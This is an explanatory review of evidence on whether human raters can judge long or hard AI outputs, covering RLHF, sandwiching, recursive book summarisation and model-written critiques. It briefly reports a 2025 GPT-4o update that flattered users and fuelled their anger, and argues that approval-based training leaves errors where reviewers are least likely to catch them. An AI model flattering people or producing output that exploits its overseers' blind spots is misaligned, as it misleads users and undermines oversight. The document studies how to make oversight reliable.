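# Can human raters reliably judge outputs they cannot fully read? Evidence from assisted and decomposed evaluation

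## The problem and how a rater's reliability is measured

Companies that build large language models pay people, called raters, to judge what the models produce. A rater may pick the better of two answers, or mark a single answer as right or wrong. Developers use these judgements to measure how good a model is and to train it. Raters can judge short answers on familiar subjects fairly well, but a summary of a novel, a long piece of code or a research report is harder to judge because checking just one would take hours.

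Researchers have tried two broad kinds of help. In decomposed evaluation, raters judge a large task by judging smaller parts of it, each of which one person can manage. In assisted evaluation, a rater judges an output with the help of a model, which writes a summary, selects quotes, gives a verdict, or writes a critique (a comment pointing out a specific flaw). In both cases, experimenters want to know whether raters with help judge more accurately than raters without it, and how much time the help adds.

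### Why training depends on the rater

Raters influence training mainly through reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) describes three steps. Developers first train a language model to follow instructions, then collect raters' preferences between its answers, and finally optimise the model for those preferences. To connect the last two steps, developers train a second model, the reward model, on raters' judgements so that it can predict them. The reward model scores each answer, and the gap between two scores predicts how likely a rater is to prefer one answer to the other. Developers then train the language model to produce answers that score high.

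No step in this procedure checks whether an answer is true. Lambert points out that the answer a rater chose is often not correct, only better than the alternative. If raters regularly prefer a confident false answer to a hesitant true one, the reward model will learn that preference and the language model will learn to satisfy it. Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026) argue in *Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think*, a paper from the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), that training on human approval removes the mistakes people notice, so the mistakes that remain are concentrated among those reviewers are least likely to catch. A rater's success rate on ordinary mistakes may therefore overstate how well the rater can catch mistakes in the output of a model trained on such ratings.

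OpenAI ran into a mild case of this problem in April 2025. An update to GPT-4o, then a model in ChatGPT, added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks. The updated model flattered people, validated their doubts and fuelled their anger, and OpenAI began to withdraw it three days after release. The company explained in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) that user feedback can favour agreeable answers, and that the update's changes together had probably weakened the main signal holding sycophancy in check. The clicks came from users, not recruited raters, and they were at most part of the cause because the update combined several changes.

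Developers no longer train models on human judgement alone. In mathematics and parts of programming, they reward a model when an automatic check confirms its answer, and Lambert treats RLHF as one of several parts of training. Raters still judge the tasks that have no such check. Some of these are easy for people, such as deciding whether a picture contains a bus. Bowkis and colleagues call others "hard to supervise", meaning that human judgement about them is systematically flawed.

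### Three obstacles to checking

Scalable oversight is the problem of supervising AI systems on tasks that are too long or too hard for people to evaluate directly. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield, 2026) compares two definitions of the term. The first, from 2016, concerns making a limited amount of human oversight sufficient. The second, from *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models* (Bowman, Hyun and colleagues, 2022), concerns overseeing systems that may outperform people at most of the skills a task requires. A rater may therefore lack either the attention or the ability to evaluate an output, and these are different problems.

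Sometimes the source is too long for the rater to read. A rater can read a one-page summary of a novel in two minutes but cannot tell whether it is faithful without knowing the novel.

Sometimes the output is too long to read in full. Bodkin and colleagues argue that the volume of AI output could overwhelm human oversight long before AI writes anything experts can't understand. They cite reports from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google that AI writes at least 75% of the companies' new code, and quote an OpenAI researcher who barely looks at raw code any more.

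A rater may also lack the expertise to judge an output. Someone who knows no French cannot check a translation into French, even if the passage is short and they have plenty of time.

More time would solve the first two problems but not the third. A single task can also combine all three, since a research report may run to fifty pages, rest on thousands of pages of sources, and concern a field the rater never studied. Even without these problems, raters make systematic errors. AISI's research agenda *Cognitive Science* lists limited attention, cognitive biases, flawed reasoning and moral blind spots among the causes, and Recchia, Mangat and colleagues also warn in *Confirmation Bias* that evaluators' biases can produce such errors.

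### Where reference answers come from

It is not obvious how to score a rater who cannot check the output. Experimenters therefore choose tasks that are too hard for the rater but not for everyone, or tasks whose answer they know beforehand. They measure the rater's accuracy against a reference answer, which they treat as correct and can obtain in four ways.

Researchers can pay someone to read the full text. The experiment on summaries of whole novels relied on people who had read the books. This is slow, which keeps samples small, and readers can still misremember a book of four hundred pages.

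Researchers can plant a flaw in an output and record whether the rater finds it. This identifies misses clearly without requiring anyone to read the whole output. However, Bowkis and colleagues expect AI agents to make mistakes that do not resemble human ones, and a person inventing errors will tend to invent human ones, so the planted flaws may not be representative. An output may also contain real flaws that nobody planted, and a rater who correctly reports one can be marked down for it.

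Researchers can test raters by asking them to judge proposed answers to questions about a story they haven't read. The experimenter already knows the correct answers, so scoring is easy and exact. But the handicap is artificial, because a rater who could settle the question by reading for half an hour is in a different position from someone who would never understand the answer.

When an output is hard to judge because it requires expertise, experts are needed. Their time is expensive, they disagree with each other, and the method works only if some expert is still better than the model.

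The reference from a full reader or an expert is thus a judgement made with more time or expertise, and it may also be wrong. *Dodging systematic human errors in scalable oversight* (Irving, 2025) proposes a protocol that assumes people err on no more than a small, known share of questions. A reader objected that nobody can verify this share where no ground truth exists. The reply was that in some cases a larger team with more expertise and time can produce a more accurate answer to compare against. This only partly answers the objection, because it doesn't cover questions where the extra people, expertise and time don't improve accuracy.

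### The sandwiching design

Cotra (2021), in *The case for aligning narrowly superhuman models*, proposed a general method for using experts. Her starting point was GPT-3, a language model that had learned from a great deal of medical text but by default imitated a random internet user when asked about an illness. In her method, researchers choose a task on which the model is more capable than one group of people and less capable than another, which "sandwiches" the model between them. They then look for a way to help the less capable group reproduce the more capable group's judgements.

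Her examples have two steps. Researchers first use demonstrations and feedback from expert software engineers to train a model to write short functions, which sets the standard. They then try to match that performance with a process that people who cannot code can carry out. The same could be done for economics or physics questions with people who know little about either subject, or for translation between English and French with people fluent in only one of them. To help the raters, she suggested using models to explain technical terms or summarise relevant papers, splitting the problem among many people, getting models to explain themselves in simpler terms, and training the raters better.

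Bowman and colleagues describe a design, called sandwiching, in which non-experts work with a model but may not use any help from experts, including anything the experts have already written. The non-experts stop when they are convinced that the model performs well, and the experts then judge whether they succeeded. The design imitates a future in which no expert can step in, but experts are still available to catch mistakes. In the first sandwiching experiment, the same team relaxed the design in two ways: raters could only chat with the model, not retrain it, and existing test answers stood in for the experts. In one task, competent readers counted as non-experts because they had only five minutes with a story that ordinarily takes 15 to 30 minutes to read.

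One commenter on the original post insisted that data from the experts stay entirely out of training, since otherwise the experiment no longer simulates their absence. Cotra agreed and wished she had stressed this more. Another commenter compared the task to a business owner who doesn't know the law drafting a contract with a lawyer who doesn't know the owner's goal. In the commenter's view, even after centuries of practice, such pairs usually do worse than an owner who knows the law would. No sandwiching experiment can directly test what happens once a model surpasses every expert. Cotra thought techniques that had worked in sandwiching experiments had a good chance of continuing to work then, provided no expertise had leaked into the tools, but she was very unsure what such work would look like.

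### Agreement, accuracy and time

The easiest thing to measure is agreement: how consistently different raters give the same label to the same item, which is how *Counting on Consensus* (2026) defines it. It needs no reference answer, which explains its popularity. Raw agreement misleads, though, because two raters who guess will sometimes coincide. Cohen's kappa, which *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) gives as a standard correction, is

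κ = (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e)

where p_o is the share of items on which two raters agree and p_e the share on which they would agree by chance, given how often each uses each label. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means no more than chance.

Correcting for chance agreement can change the result drastically. In *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026), scientists judged whether individual points in reviews of scientific papers were correct. On points from human reviewers, two scientists agreed 84.7% of the time, but kappa was 0.12. That kappa implies that chance alone would have produced about 83% agreement, as happens when both raters call roughly nine points in ten correct. Gwet's AC1, a different correction, was 0.81 on the same data, which is conventionally considered "almost perfect". A single agreement figure is therefore hard to interpret without knowing how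 lopsided the labels were.

Even a sound agreement figure does not measure accuracy, since two raters who believe the same fluent falsehood agree perfectly and are both wrong. Irving distinguishes random noise from systematic error; enough repeated sampling overcomes only the noise. Both seem to be present in a fact-checking study by Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025), *Human-AI Complementarity*. Individual raters matched the reference 75.1% of the time, and a majority vote over several raters raised that to 80.6%. Voting cancelled some of the noise, but nearly a fifth of the verdicts were still wrong, and much of that was presumably error the raters shared.

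When there is no reference answer, agreement between raters may be the only available measure of their reliability. In *TASTE*, Baig, Joren and Benton (2026) asked experienced researchers to compare proposals for AI safety research. Estimated agreement rose from 53% to 68% after the researchers discussed their differences in pairs and the team kept only judgements made with strong confidence. It reached 77% in the final set, which kept only pairs of proposals whose scores were well apart. The team checked each judgement against researchers from a different discussion pair, so the rise doesn't only reflect partners persuading each other. Some disagreements also came from misreadings, and correcting those probably improved accuracy. However, the filters removed the hard cases, and it is unknown whether the preferred proposals would have led to better research.

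Accuracy is the share of a rater's judgements that match the reference. It can hide the error that matters most in training, which is accepting wrong outputs. If 90 outputs in 100 are right, a rater who approves everything has an accuracy of 90% but a false acceptance rate, the share of wrong outputs that the rater judges to be right, of 100%.

Time per judgement should also be measured. Unaided raters in the study by Jain and colleagues averaged 25.2 ratings an hour, or about two minutes and 23 seconds per rating. Help that doubled this time would have to improve reliability more than simply paying a second rater would.

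### A worked example

In a hypothetical set of 100 outputs, 60 are right and 40 are wrong. A rater working alone judges 70 of the 100 correctly. An assistant, here a model that gives a verdict on each output, judges 80 correctly. The rater is correct on 58 of the 80 outputs that the assistant judges correctly and on 12 of the 20 that it misjudges.

| | Correct where the assistant is correct (of 80) | Correct where the assistant is mistaken (of 20) | Total correct | Wrong outputs accepted (of 40) |
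|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rater alone | 58 | 12 | 70 | 12 |
| Assistant alone | 80 | 0 | 80 | 15 |
| Rater who accepts every verdict | 80 | 0 | 80 | 15 |
| Rater who follows only the good verdicts | 80 | 12 | 92 | 6 |

Now the rater sees the assistant's verdicts, finds the first dozen sensible, and starts accepting all of them. Accuracy rises from 70 to 80. An experimenter who compared only raters with and without help would report a gain of ten points. Yet the rater no longer catches any of the assistant's 20 mistakes, 12 of which they would have caught unaided. This is over-reliance, which means following the assistant where it is wrong and so doing worse on those items than without help. Under-reliance means rejecting or ignoring the assistant where it is right. A rater who disregarded every verdict would stay at 70 and miss the 22 corrections the assistant could have provided.

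The problem becomes visible when the rater's accuracy is compared with the assistant-alone baseline, which is the accuracy one gets by accepting the assistant's verdict every time. Here that baseline is 80%, so the rater has added nothing. This situation is realistic. In the study by Jain and colleagues, the AI rater alone reached 87.7%, against 75.1% for individual raters. Raising those raters to 85% would have looked like a success, but they would still have been less accurate than the AI rater alone.

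The false acceptance rate, in the last column, rises from 30% to 37.5% even as accuracy improves, because the assistant in this example errs mostly by approving bad work. If developers train on these judgements, they will reward more wrong outputs than if the rater had no help.

A total of 80 also does not show that the rater has stopped thinking. Another rater might reach the same total with 72 correct judgements where the assistant is correct and 8 where it is mistaken, by distrusting some good verdicts and catching some bad ones. The two raters have the same accuracy but need opposite advice, and an experimenter can tell them apart only by splitting the results according to whether the assistant was right.

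## Judging summaries of whole novels

In 2021 researchers at OpenAI ran a large experiment in decomposed evaluation. They trained versions of GPT-3 to summarise entire books, most of them novels, using feedback from raters who had not read the books (Wu, Ouyang and colleagues, *Recursively Summarizing Books with Human Feedback*, 2021). OpenAI presented the project as a test of scalable oversight in its public announcement, *Summarizing books with human feedback* (2021).

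Novels suit this kind of test because they are long and hard to summarise. The training books averaged more than 100,000 words, and a chapter of fiction rarely states its point in a single sentence.

### How the procedure splits a book

A fixed program cuts the text into chunks of about 600 tokens (words or pieces of words), which is a page or two. The model summarises each chunk in at most 128 tokens. The program then joins 10 to 13 of these summaries, and the model summarises the result as though it were a passage of the book. Further rounds combine up to eight summaries at a time until only one is left.

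An average book is split into about 200 chunks, whose summaries are condensed into about 20 at the next level. Wu and colleagues call a task's distance from the original text its height. Summarising a chunk has height 0, and summarising a string of chunk summaries has height 1. The summary of the whole book usually has height 3, which means the story has gone through four rounds of summarising by the model.

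A passage from the middle of a novel makes little sense to someone who doesn't know the characters. The program therefore also supplies summaries of earlier passages from the same level, as many as fit in the model's 2,048-token context window.

Every task is to shorten a text, so one model can do them all and raters can follow the same instructions throughout. Training followed the usual RLHF steps. Raters first wrote summaries for the model to imitate, then compared pairs of the model's own summaries. They looked for accuracy, coherence and coverage, which meant including only what was important. At higher levels they also favoured summaries that drew out themes over ones that listed events. They judged each summary relative to its length, because otherwise they would tend to prefer the longer one. OpenAI trained the raters and paid them by the hour, and a second rater often reviewed their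 work.

### What raters checked the summaries against

Raters judged each summary only against the text that the model had just shortened. At the lowest level, this text was a passage of the book. At every higher level, it was a series of summaries that the model had written earlier. Raters had to treat those summaries as true, so a new summary that faithfully repeated an earlier mistake counted as accurate. During training, no rater compared the summary of a whole book with the book.

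In an appendix, Wu and colleagues describe an ideal procedure in which the rater judges a summary against the whole stretch of the book it covers. The rater would use the lower-level summaries only as an aid, and could open the original text whenever they were confusing or contradicted each other. The team thought this might have reduced the errors that built up from level to level, but decided against it because the available models could take in only a limited amount of text, and because it would have complicated the software and made the raters' work somewhat harder.

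The experiment therefore mixes decomposed and assisted evaluation. Above the lowest level, raters depend on material written by the model they are supposed to supervise. In later work, researchers gave raters critiques, which do not replace the source.

### Where the time saving comes from

Raters took over 12 hours on average to read a book and over an hour more to summarize it. A decomposed task, either writing one summary or making three comparisons, took 10 to 15 minutes. Reading and summarizing a whole book therefore took over 50 times as long. Wu and colleagues estimated that the time raters spent on 100,000 summaries and comparisons would have been enough to read and summarize at most 2,000 whole books.

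That calculation compares one judgement about a whole book with one judgement about a small piece of a book. The result changes if someone wants every piece checked. At the lowest level, the team estimated 2.5 minutes to read a chunk and 1.5 minutes to compare two summaries of it.

| Work | Time |
|---|---|
| Read a book and write a summary of it | over 13 hours |
| One decomposed task (one written summary or three comparisons) | 10 to 15 minutes |
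| One comparison for each of 200 chunks | about 13 hours 20 minutes |
| The same, plus some two dozen higher-level comparisons at the same speed | about 15 hours |
| One comparison for each of the first 10 to 13 chunks | 40 to 52 minutes |

Checking every part of a book takes more total time than reading the book and judging only the summary of the whole book, because people still have to read all the text and also evaluate 200 small summaries. Splitting the work does let many people share it, which would be valuable for a source that no one person could finish.

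Raters save work by checking only a sample of the tasks, and the researchers rely on the model to apply what it learns from them to the rest. In this experiment the model did so surprisingly well. One version was trained only on the first 10 to 13 chunks of each book (roughly a twentieth of the text) and the single summary that joined them. It summarised whole books about as well as a version trained on tasks from every level.

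Sampling is therefore a reasonable way to train a model but a poor way to verify a particular summary. Suppose a rater checks a random 20 of a book's 200 chunk summaries. If ten of the 200 contain a serious error, the rater has about a two-in-three chance of checking at least one of them. If only one does, the chance is one in ten.

### The verdict of people who had read the books

For the final test, Wu and colleagues used the 40 most popular books of 2020 according to Goodreads, a website where readers rate books. None of the books were in the models' training data. Two raters read each book, and each wrote a summary. Each then scored the other's summary and summaries by several models from 1 to 7.

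The best model, which had 175 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts), received a 6 for over 5% of its summaries and a 5 for over 15%. According to OpenAI, a 6 is similar to the average score of a human-written summary. On average, though, the model's summaries were significantly worse than the human ones. Its summaries of nonfiction scored better than those of fiction, and all six nonfiction books were among the 11 whose model summaries scored highest.

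The two readers of a book agreed nearly 80% of the time about which of the model's summaries were better. Guessing would give 50%, ignoring ties, so the readers largely shared a standard. A rater working from parts would therefore probably not agree with either reader much more often than the readers agreed with each other.

Suzanne Redfearn's *In an Instant*, one of the 40 books, illustrates what these scores meant. In the novel, a girl called Finn dies in a car crash and watches over the survivors as a ghost. One summary from the 175-billion-parameter model states that the crash killed someone called Mo, but has Mo at a wedding two paragraphs later. It never mentions Finn. The summary received 2 out of 7 overall and 1.5 for accuracy. Someone who hadn't read the book would have noticed the contradiction but could not have worked out who had really died.

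Mixed-up characters were the most common and serious problem that raters reported. The model also missed the central points of some books, and one summary of Barack Obama's *A Promised Land* never mentioned his presidency. Another summary, of a prequel to the *Hunger Games* trilogy, included characters who appear only in the trilogy, presumably because of the model's original training.

### How errors accumulate

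Readers gave the whole-book summaries much lower scores than raters gave any of the individual tasks. Wu and colleagues found this unsurprising, because a whole-book summary contains the errors from every level beneath it.

A simple calculation shows how large the effect can be. Suppose that in each of four rounds of summarising, 95% of the statements are faithful to the text the model was given, and that no error is later repaired or dropped. The share of statements in the final summary that are faithful to the book is then

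0.95⁴ ≈ 0.81.

A rater at any level would find one statement in 20 wrong, while someone who had read the book would find almost one in five wrong. Real errors accumulate less evenly. Some disappear when the next summary omits them, but a mistake about who a character is can distort everything that follows.

The best-known example from the experiment comes from *Pride and Prejudice*. In one passage someone asks the heroine for her hand, and the rest of the chapter shows that the request is for a dance. The chunk did not include enough of the chapter to show this, so the model wrote that she was asked for "her hand in marriage". A rater who saw only the same chunk could easily have accepted that. The problem would get worse one level up, where the input would include the proposal. A rater following the instructions on coverage would have reason to mark down a summary that left it out, because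 a marriage proposal is an important event in a novel.

Some information is lost even when no step contains a mistake. A novelist may build a character's resentment through dozens of small remarks, each too minor for a chapter summary. In a mystery, a detail from an early chapter may become important only at the end. Each short summary is right to omit such details by the standard its rater applies, but the summary of the book still misses a main theme. Better raters would not solve this, because the information is gone before they see the text. Wu and colleagues left open which other tasks people can divide without such losses. Other researchers have studied that question by splitting arguments into steps.

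Raters also agreed with each other less often when they found the input summaries from lower levels incoherent. Their judgements were therefore noisiest high in the tree, where errors from below had collected and good feedback was most needed.

Noisy ratings may help explain why training on tasks from the whole tree did not produce better book summaries than training on the opening chunks and their joint summary. The last 175-billion-parameter model trained on the whole tree was noticeably worse than the one before it. Wu and colleagues suggested several other causes. They had done little tuning of the large models, and only about a third of the reinforcement learning tasks came from the lowest level, where most of the work on a real book happens. They also could not rule out a programming error or bad luck. Ratings of higher-level summaries added little in this project, but that isn't strong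 evidence that such ratings can't help.

### The comparison that is missing

Wu and colleagues never compared part-based and whole-book judgements of the same summary. They could have asked one group of raters to score the final summaries of the 40 test books against the lower-level summaries, then compared those scores with the ones from people who had read the books. They had already paid for the reading, which was the expensive part.

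Without that comparison, nobody can calculate a false acceptance rate for the method. The lower scores for whole books suggest that part-based judgements are too generous on average, but they do not show which summaries are overrated.

Some indirect evidence concerns models rather than individual summaries. The last full-tree model scored worse than its predecessor on the separate tasks, and people who had read the books later also judged it worse. The researchers also varied the temperature, which controls how random the model's word choices are. The temperatures that worked best for chunks also worked best for whole books.

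Compared with the model trained on opening chunks, the best full-tree model scored worse at the lower levels and better at the higher level, yet readers of the books rated the two about equally. Someone with only the part-based scores would not have known how to weigh the levels against each other.

Part-based ratings therefore helped pick the better of two models in the few cases where the team could check. That may be nearly all a developer training a model needs. But someone relying on a single book summary needs to know whether it is faithful, and the experiment does not show that part-based ratings can determine this.

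### Splitting the summary instead of the book

Later researchers left the source whole and instead divided the summary into short statements that a rater could check individually against the full text. Krishna, Bransom and colleagues (2023) tested this approach in *LongEval*, after surveying 162 papers on summaries of at least 150 words. They found that 73% of those papers included no human evaluation of the long summaries.

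The team used 120 summaries of science-fiction stories and biomedical articles. The stories averaged about 5,200 words and the articles about 3,100, both far shorter than a novel. Some raters scored each summary as a whole for faithfulness. Others marked each roughly clause-length piece as supported by the source or not, and the score was the share of supported pieces. Three raters judged each item.

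Scores built from clauses varied much less between raters. The average standard deviation on a 100-point scale fell from 14.0 to 7.8. For the stories alone, it fell from 18.5 to 6.8. The drop was smallest, from 11.7 to 9.3, for article summaries in which the researchers had stopped the model from copying long phrases. Both methods ranked the summarisers in the same order.

Part of this improvement probably comes from averaging many yes-or-no answers. Disagreements in opposite directions cancel out, so the totals lie closer together even if raters disagree about many clauses. The whole-summary scores for the stories also came from different raters, in an earlier project. And lower spread shows only that raters agree, not that their scores are accurate. Even so, marking individual clauses is useful in practice because it shows where the errors are.

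Judging every clause is slow, so Krishna and colleagues calculated what would have happened if raters had judged a random half of the clauses. They compared the resulting ranking of summaries with the ranking from all the clauses using Kendall's tau, which is 1 for identical rankings and 0 for unrelated ones. Tau was between 0.78 and 0.89, which means that, leaving ties aside, 89 to 95 of every 100 pairs of summaries stayed in the same order. The spread between raters rose by 30 to 40%. For the articles, judging 30% of the clauses or fewer left more spread than scoring the summary as a whole.

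These figures slightly overstate how well the shortcut works, because the sampled half is also part of the full score it is compared with. Checking half the summary also saves raters less than half the work, since they still have to know the source. Krishna and colleagues warned that sampling may fail for summaries with very few errors, although they found plenty of errors in the systems of the time. This weakness matters more as summarisers improve, because a rater who checks half of a summary with one false clause has an even chance of missing the error.

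The same study tested a simple form of assisted evaluation. The researchers planted errors in 50 clauses by swapping names or negating statements, and mixed these with 50 unaltered clauses. Raters judged the clauses without help, with source sentences highlighted by a program, or with source sentences the researchers had highlighted.

| Help | Accuracy | Median time per clause | Median time per clause, first five clauses |
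|---|---|---|---|
| None | 93% | 41.4 seconds | 115.6 seconds |
| Highlights from a program | 92% | 48.2 seconds | 84.6 seconds |
| Highlights from the researchers | 92% | 40.4 seconds | 60.4 seconds |

Highlights saved time at the start but almost none overall, because raters soon knew the story well enough to find things themselves. They did not improve accuracy, even when the right sentences were picked out by hand. However, accuracy was 93%, which left little room for improvement, and swapped names and negations are probably easier to spot than the subtler errors a model makes. The researchers asked five raters whether the highlights alone would have been enough to judge by. For the stories, three said no and two said only sometimes. Most thought they needed to read the whole source, which the raters in the OpenAI experiment did not do.

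### Why verdicts on whole summaries are lenient

More recent evidence gives another reason to judge a summary piece by piece. Datasets for testing summarisers usually count a summary as faithful only if every sentence in it is. Zhang, Feng and Zhou (2026), in *Averaging Bias*, asked whether raters who give one verdict on a whole summary apply that rule. They suspected that raters also judge a summary faithful when most, but not all, of its sentences are.

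The datasets held no human judgements of single sentences, so the team had five language models judge each one. They combined the sentence judgements by taking either the minimum, which follows the strict rule, or the average. On two of the four datasets, the average correlated better than the minimum with the raters' verdicts for all five models. On the other two, this was true for three of the five models, and the differences were small.

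The team also looked at summaries that raters had passed but in which all five models had flagged a sentence. These made up between 2% and 40% of the summaries that raters had passed. A manual check against the source found that 61 of the 78 flagged sentences across the four datasets were unfaithful, with the share ranging from 50% to 89%. The check was small and the summaries averaged only two to eight sentences, so these numbers can't be applied directly to novels. But raters who overlook a bad sentence in a four-sentence summary seem unlikely to do better when the summary has 40 sentences.

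People who know the source thoroughly can be lenient too. In *Reading Subtext* (2024), Subbiah, Zhang and colleagues asked nine writers to judge AI summaries of their own unpublished short stories, 25 in all. This saved reading time, since a stranger can need more than an hour to read one story and evaluate a summary. The writers found faithfulness mistakes in over half the summaries from each of three models.

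The nine writers first scored each summary from 1 to 4 for faithfulness, and seven of them then marked individual errors. Summaries that a writer had scored 4 contained an average of 0.89 faithfulness errors marked by that same writer, about as many as summaries scored 3. The writers may have considered some of these errors too trivial to affect the score. But a developer who collected only the overall scores would have trained on top scores for many summaries that contained errors.

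### What raters can judge without the book

By 2023, researchers could have GPT-4 summarise a book without training it for the task. *BooookScore* (Chang, Goyal and colleagues, 2023) compared the earlier procedure of summarising chunks and merging the summaries with a method in which the model reads through the book and keeps updating a single summary.

The study used 100 recently published books, because a model might remember existing summaries of famous ones. The books averaged 190,000 tokens, which the team considered too long for raters to judge whether the summaries were faithful to them. Instead, four experienced proofreaders read the summaries without the books, highlighted anything confusing, and wrote down the question it raised. This took about 30 minutes per summary.

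The proofreaders marked 1,193 problems, most often a person or event that the summary mentioned without enough explanation. Other members of the group reviewed the marked passages and upheld 79.7% of them. The team did not measure how many problems the proofreaders missed.

Coherence problems sometimes point to factual errors. In one summary a character "marries his brother Malcolm to Cynthia", and a proofreader asked how this could be, given that Cynthia was the brothers' mother. Most factual errors don't make a summary incoherent. A Claude 2 summary of Janika Oza's *A History of Burning* gave a character the wrong mother. A sentence can read smoothly with the wrong name in it, so only someone who knows the book can spot the error.

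Raters who have not read the book may also reward detail, even though they cannot tell whether it is true. In a separate comparison, the proofreaders found the continuously updated summaries more detailed, by 83% to 11%, although those summaries had more than twice as many marked coherence problems. Some preferred them overall because of the detail.

### What raters can judge after reading it

In *FABLES*, Kim, Chang and colleagues (2024) tested the faithfulness of book summaries without paying anyone to read the books. They recruited 14 people who reported having already read one or more novels published in 2023 or 2024. Five models summarised 26 of these novels, and GPT-4 broke the summaries into 3,158 claims. The raters labelled each claim as faithful, unfaithful, partly supported or impossible to verify. They could search the full text, and they supplied quotations as evidence where possible.

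Judging the five summaries of one book took about 11 hours and cost $200. The raters had already read the book, which is the most time-consuming part of checking a summary, but they still needed more than two hours per summary, or between five and six minutes per claim.

The raters judged 91% of Claude 3 Opus's claims faithful, the highest rate among the five models. The others ranged from 69% to 78%. These models date from early 2024 and current ones are far stronger, so the figures are mainly of historical interest. They still show how averaging differs from the strict rule. At 91%, a summary with 23 claims contains about two that a reader would not fully accept, and only five summaries in the study consisted entirely of faithful claims.

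Kim and colleagues examined 205 unfaithful claims and found that half could be refuted only by indirect reasoning over the story. For instance, one summary described a character confronting another about a stolen manuscript, which never happens in the book. No passage directly contradicts such a claim, so a rater has to know that the scene appears nowhere in the book.

This also limits how much quotations can help. To test whether models could replace the human raters, the team asked GPT-4 Turbo to verify claims from seven of the books. They scored it by F1 on unfaithful claims, which is high only when a judge finds most of the false claims and raises few false alarms. GPT-4 Turbo scored 25.9 out of 100 with the quotations human raters had selected, and 38.6 with the whole book. Claude 3 Opus did best, at 58.2 with the whole book, but the team still considered it too unreliable to use.

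Raters cannot tell from a list of claims what a summary leaves out. In their general comments, however, they complained of missing information in 52% of the summaries by Claude 3 Opus and 85% of those by GPT-3.5 Turbo. Splitting a summary into claims therefore needs to be combined with some judgement of the whole summary by someone who knows what the book is about.

*VeriTrail* (2025), which later drew on the dataset, presents a method for finding unsupported statements in a layered summary and tracing them to the stage where they arose. The team produced new summaries of 22 of the books and kept every intermediate version, which the original dataset had not preserved. Of the 734 claims extracted from the final summaries, about half repeated information that the earlier raters had found faithful, and the team labelled the rest by hand. Such tracing could catch an error like the supposed marriage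 proposal at the lowest level, before later summaries build on it. When the evidence fits two stages equally well, the method names both.

Even people who have read the whole source miss errors in its summary. *STORYSUMM* (2024), a dataset of short-story summaries, compared several ways for people to look for errors. Experts caught 93% of the flawed summaries with easy errors, meaning those that all three ordinary raters had also found, but a smaller share of those with hard errors. The experts' agreement, measured by a multi-rater version of kappa, was only between 0.2 and 0.4. The researchers thought this was probably because the experts judged each summary as a whole.

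Raters do better when they have something to compare a summary with. *LongNovel* (2026) is a dataset of summaries of Chinese novels and English book chapters, with source texts of about 16,000 to 100,000 tokens. Some summaries contain errors that models made on their own, and others contain errors that models added at the researchers' request. Finding these errors often requires comparing distant chapters. Two raters checked 204 of the summaries, seeing each flawed version next to a sound one, with the source available. Their agreement on whether a summary contained invented content was 0.902.

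The sound version makes the task much easier, because the rater can look up the points where the two texts differ instead of checking every sentence. Raters who compare two new summaries for training get some of the same benefit, but they have no guarantee that either summary is sound. If both contain the same error, comparing them won't reveal it.

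## Model-written critiques of summaries and code

A critique could point out an error that a comparison would miss because both summaries share it. Teams at OpenAI trained language models to write critiques and measured whether the critiques helped raters find more flaws in short summaries (2022) and in code (2024).

### Why a stated flaw should be easier to check

The method assumes that people can check a stated flaw more easily than they can find one. In an example from *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues, 2024), a user asks for a Python function that opens files only inside a folder called "/safedir". ChatGPT's function accepts any path that begins with those characters, and the critique points out that a folder with a similar name would pass the test. A rater could read the function several times without noticing this, but once told, needs only a few seconds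 to see that "/safedir-old" also begins with "/safedir".

Logic puzzles show the same asymmetry more clearly. *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators* (Saunders, Yeh et al., 2022) uses puzzles that ask for true and false values satisfying a long list of conditions. To show that a proposed solution fails, a critic only has to name one condition it violates, and anyone can check that condition without reading the others. If all flaws were this easy to check, raters could supervise answers far beyond their own ability by accepting only those to which a capable critic could find no valid objection.

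Many flaws are hard to confirm even after a critique points them out. If a critique says that something is missing, the rater has to search the whole work to confirm it. In *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers*, an AI reviewer's complaint about a paper's code seemed correct to one scientist, who had not read all the code and could not rule out that the missing check was elsewhere. On another paper, a scientist checked AI reviewers' points with Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, and so relied on one model to judge another. Saunders and colleagues concede that some objections are as hard to judge as the original answer. An objection to a climate plan, for example, may depend on a difficult question in economics.

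### Finding flaws in short summaries

In the 2022 experiment, raters judged summaries of one aspect of a text, such as a story's setting. One story was about a king called "Minecraft Steve". A summary described the setting as a medieval kingdom, and the critique was that the summary should mention that the setting was a video game.

The researchers trained a model to imitate critiques written by raters. The same model also wrote some of the summaries it critiqued. The main test used passages of 2,048 to 3,840 tokens, or very roughly 1,500 to 2,900 words. Each question had three answers: one by the model, one by a rater trying to answer well, and one in which the same rater had planted an error that was hard to spot.

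Other raters then listed every flaw they could find in a summary. Half of them worked alone. The rest saw up to eight model-written critiques, with duplicates removed and the most promising listed first, and could adopt any of them with a click. There were six conditions: three kinds of summary, each judged with and without critiques. A different rater took each condition. Raters had no time limit and were told to read only as much of the passage as they needed, but to be thorough.

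With the model's help, raters reported about 50% more critiques. Most came straight from the model, and raters edited only 15.3% of the ones they adopted. The largest increase was in minor flaws and omissions, though raters also reported more factual errors and serious flaws.

A longer list of critiques is not necessarily better, because raters may have accepted whatever the model suggested. To check this, the people who had written the misleading summaries looked at whether other raters had found the planted errors and judged whether each remaining critique was valid.

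| Misleading summaries | Without help | With critiques |
|---|---|---|
| Planted error found | 27% | 45% |
| Critiques judged valid | 73% | 71% |
| Valid critiques per summary | 0.62 | 0.96 |

The gain of 18 percentage points is about two and a half times its standard error, so it is unlikely to be due to chance. Even with help, raters missed the planted error more often than they found it. The study gives no assistant-alone baseline, which here would be the share of planted errors that the model's critiques named. Without it, readers cannot tell how often raters overlooked an error that the model had pointed out.

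The share of valid critiques was nearly the same with and without help, which is reassuring. But raters with help reported more critiques in total, so they also reported more invalid ones. The figures in the table imply about 0.4 invalid critiques per summary with help and 0.2 without.

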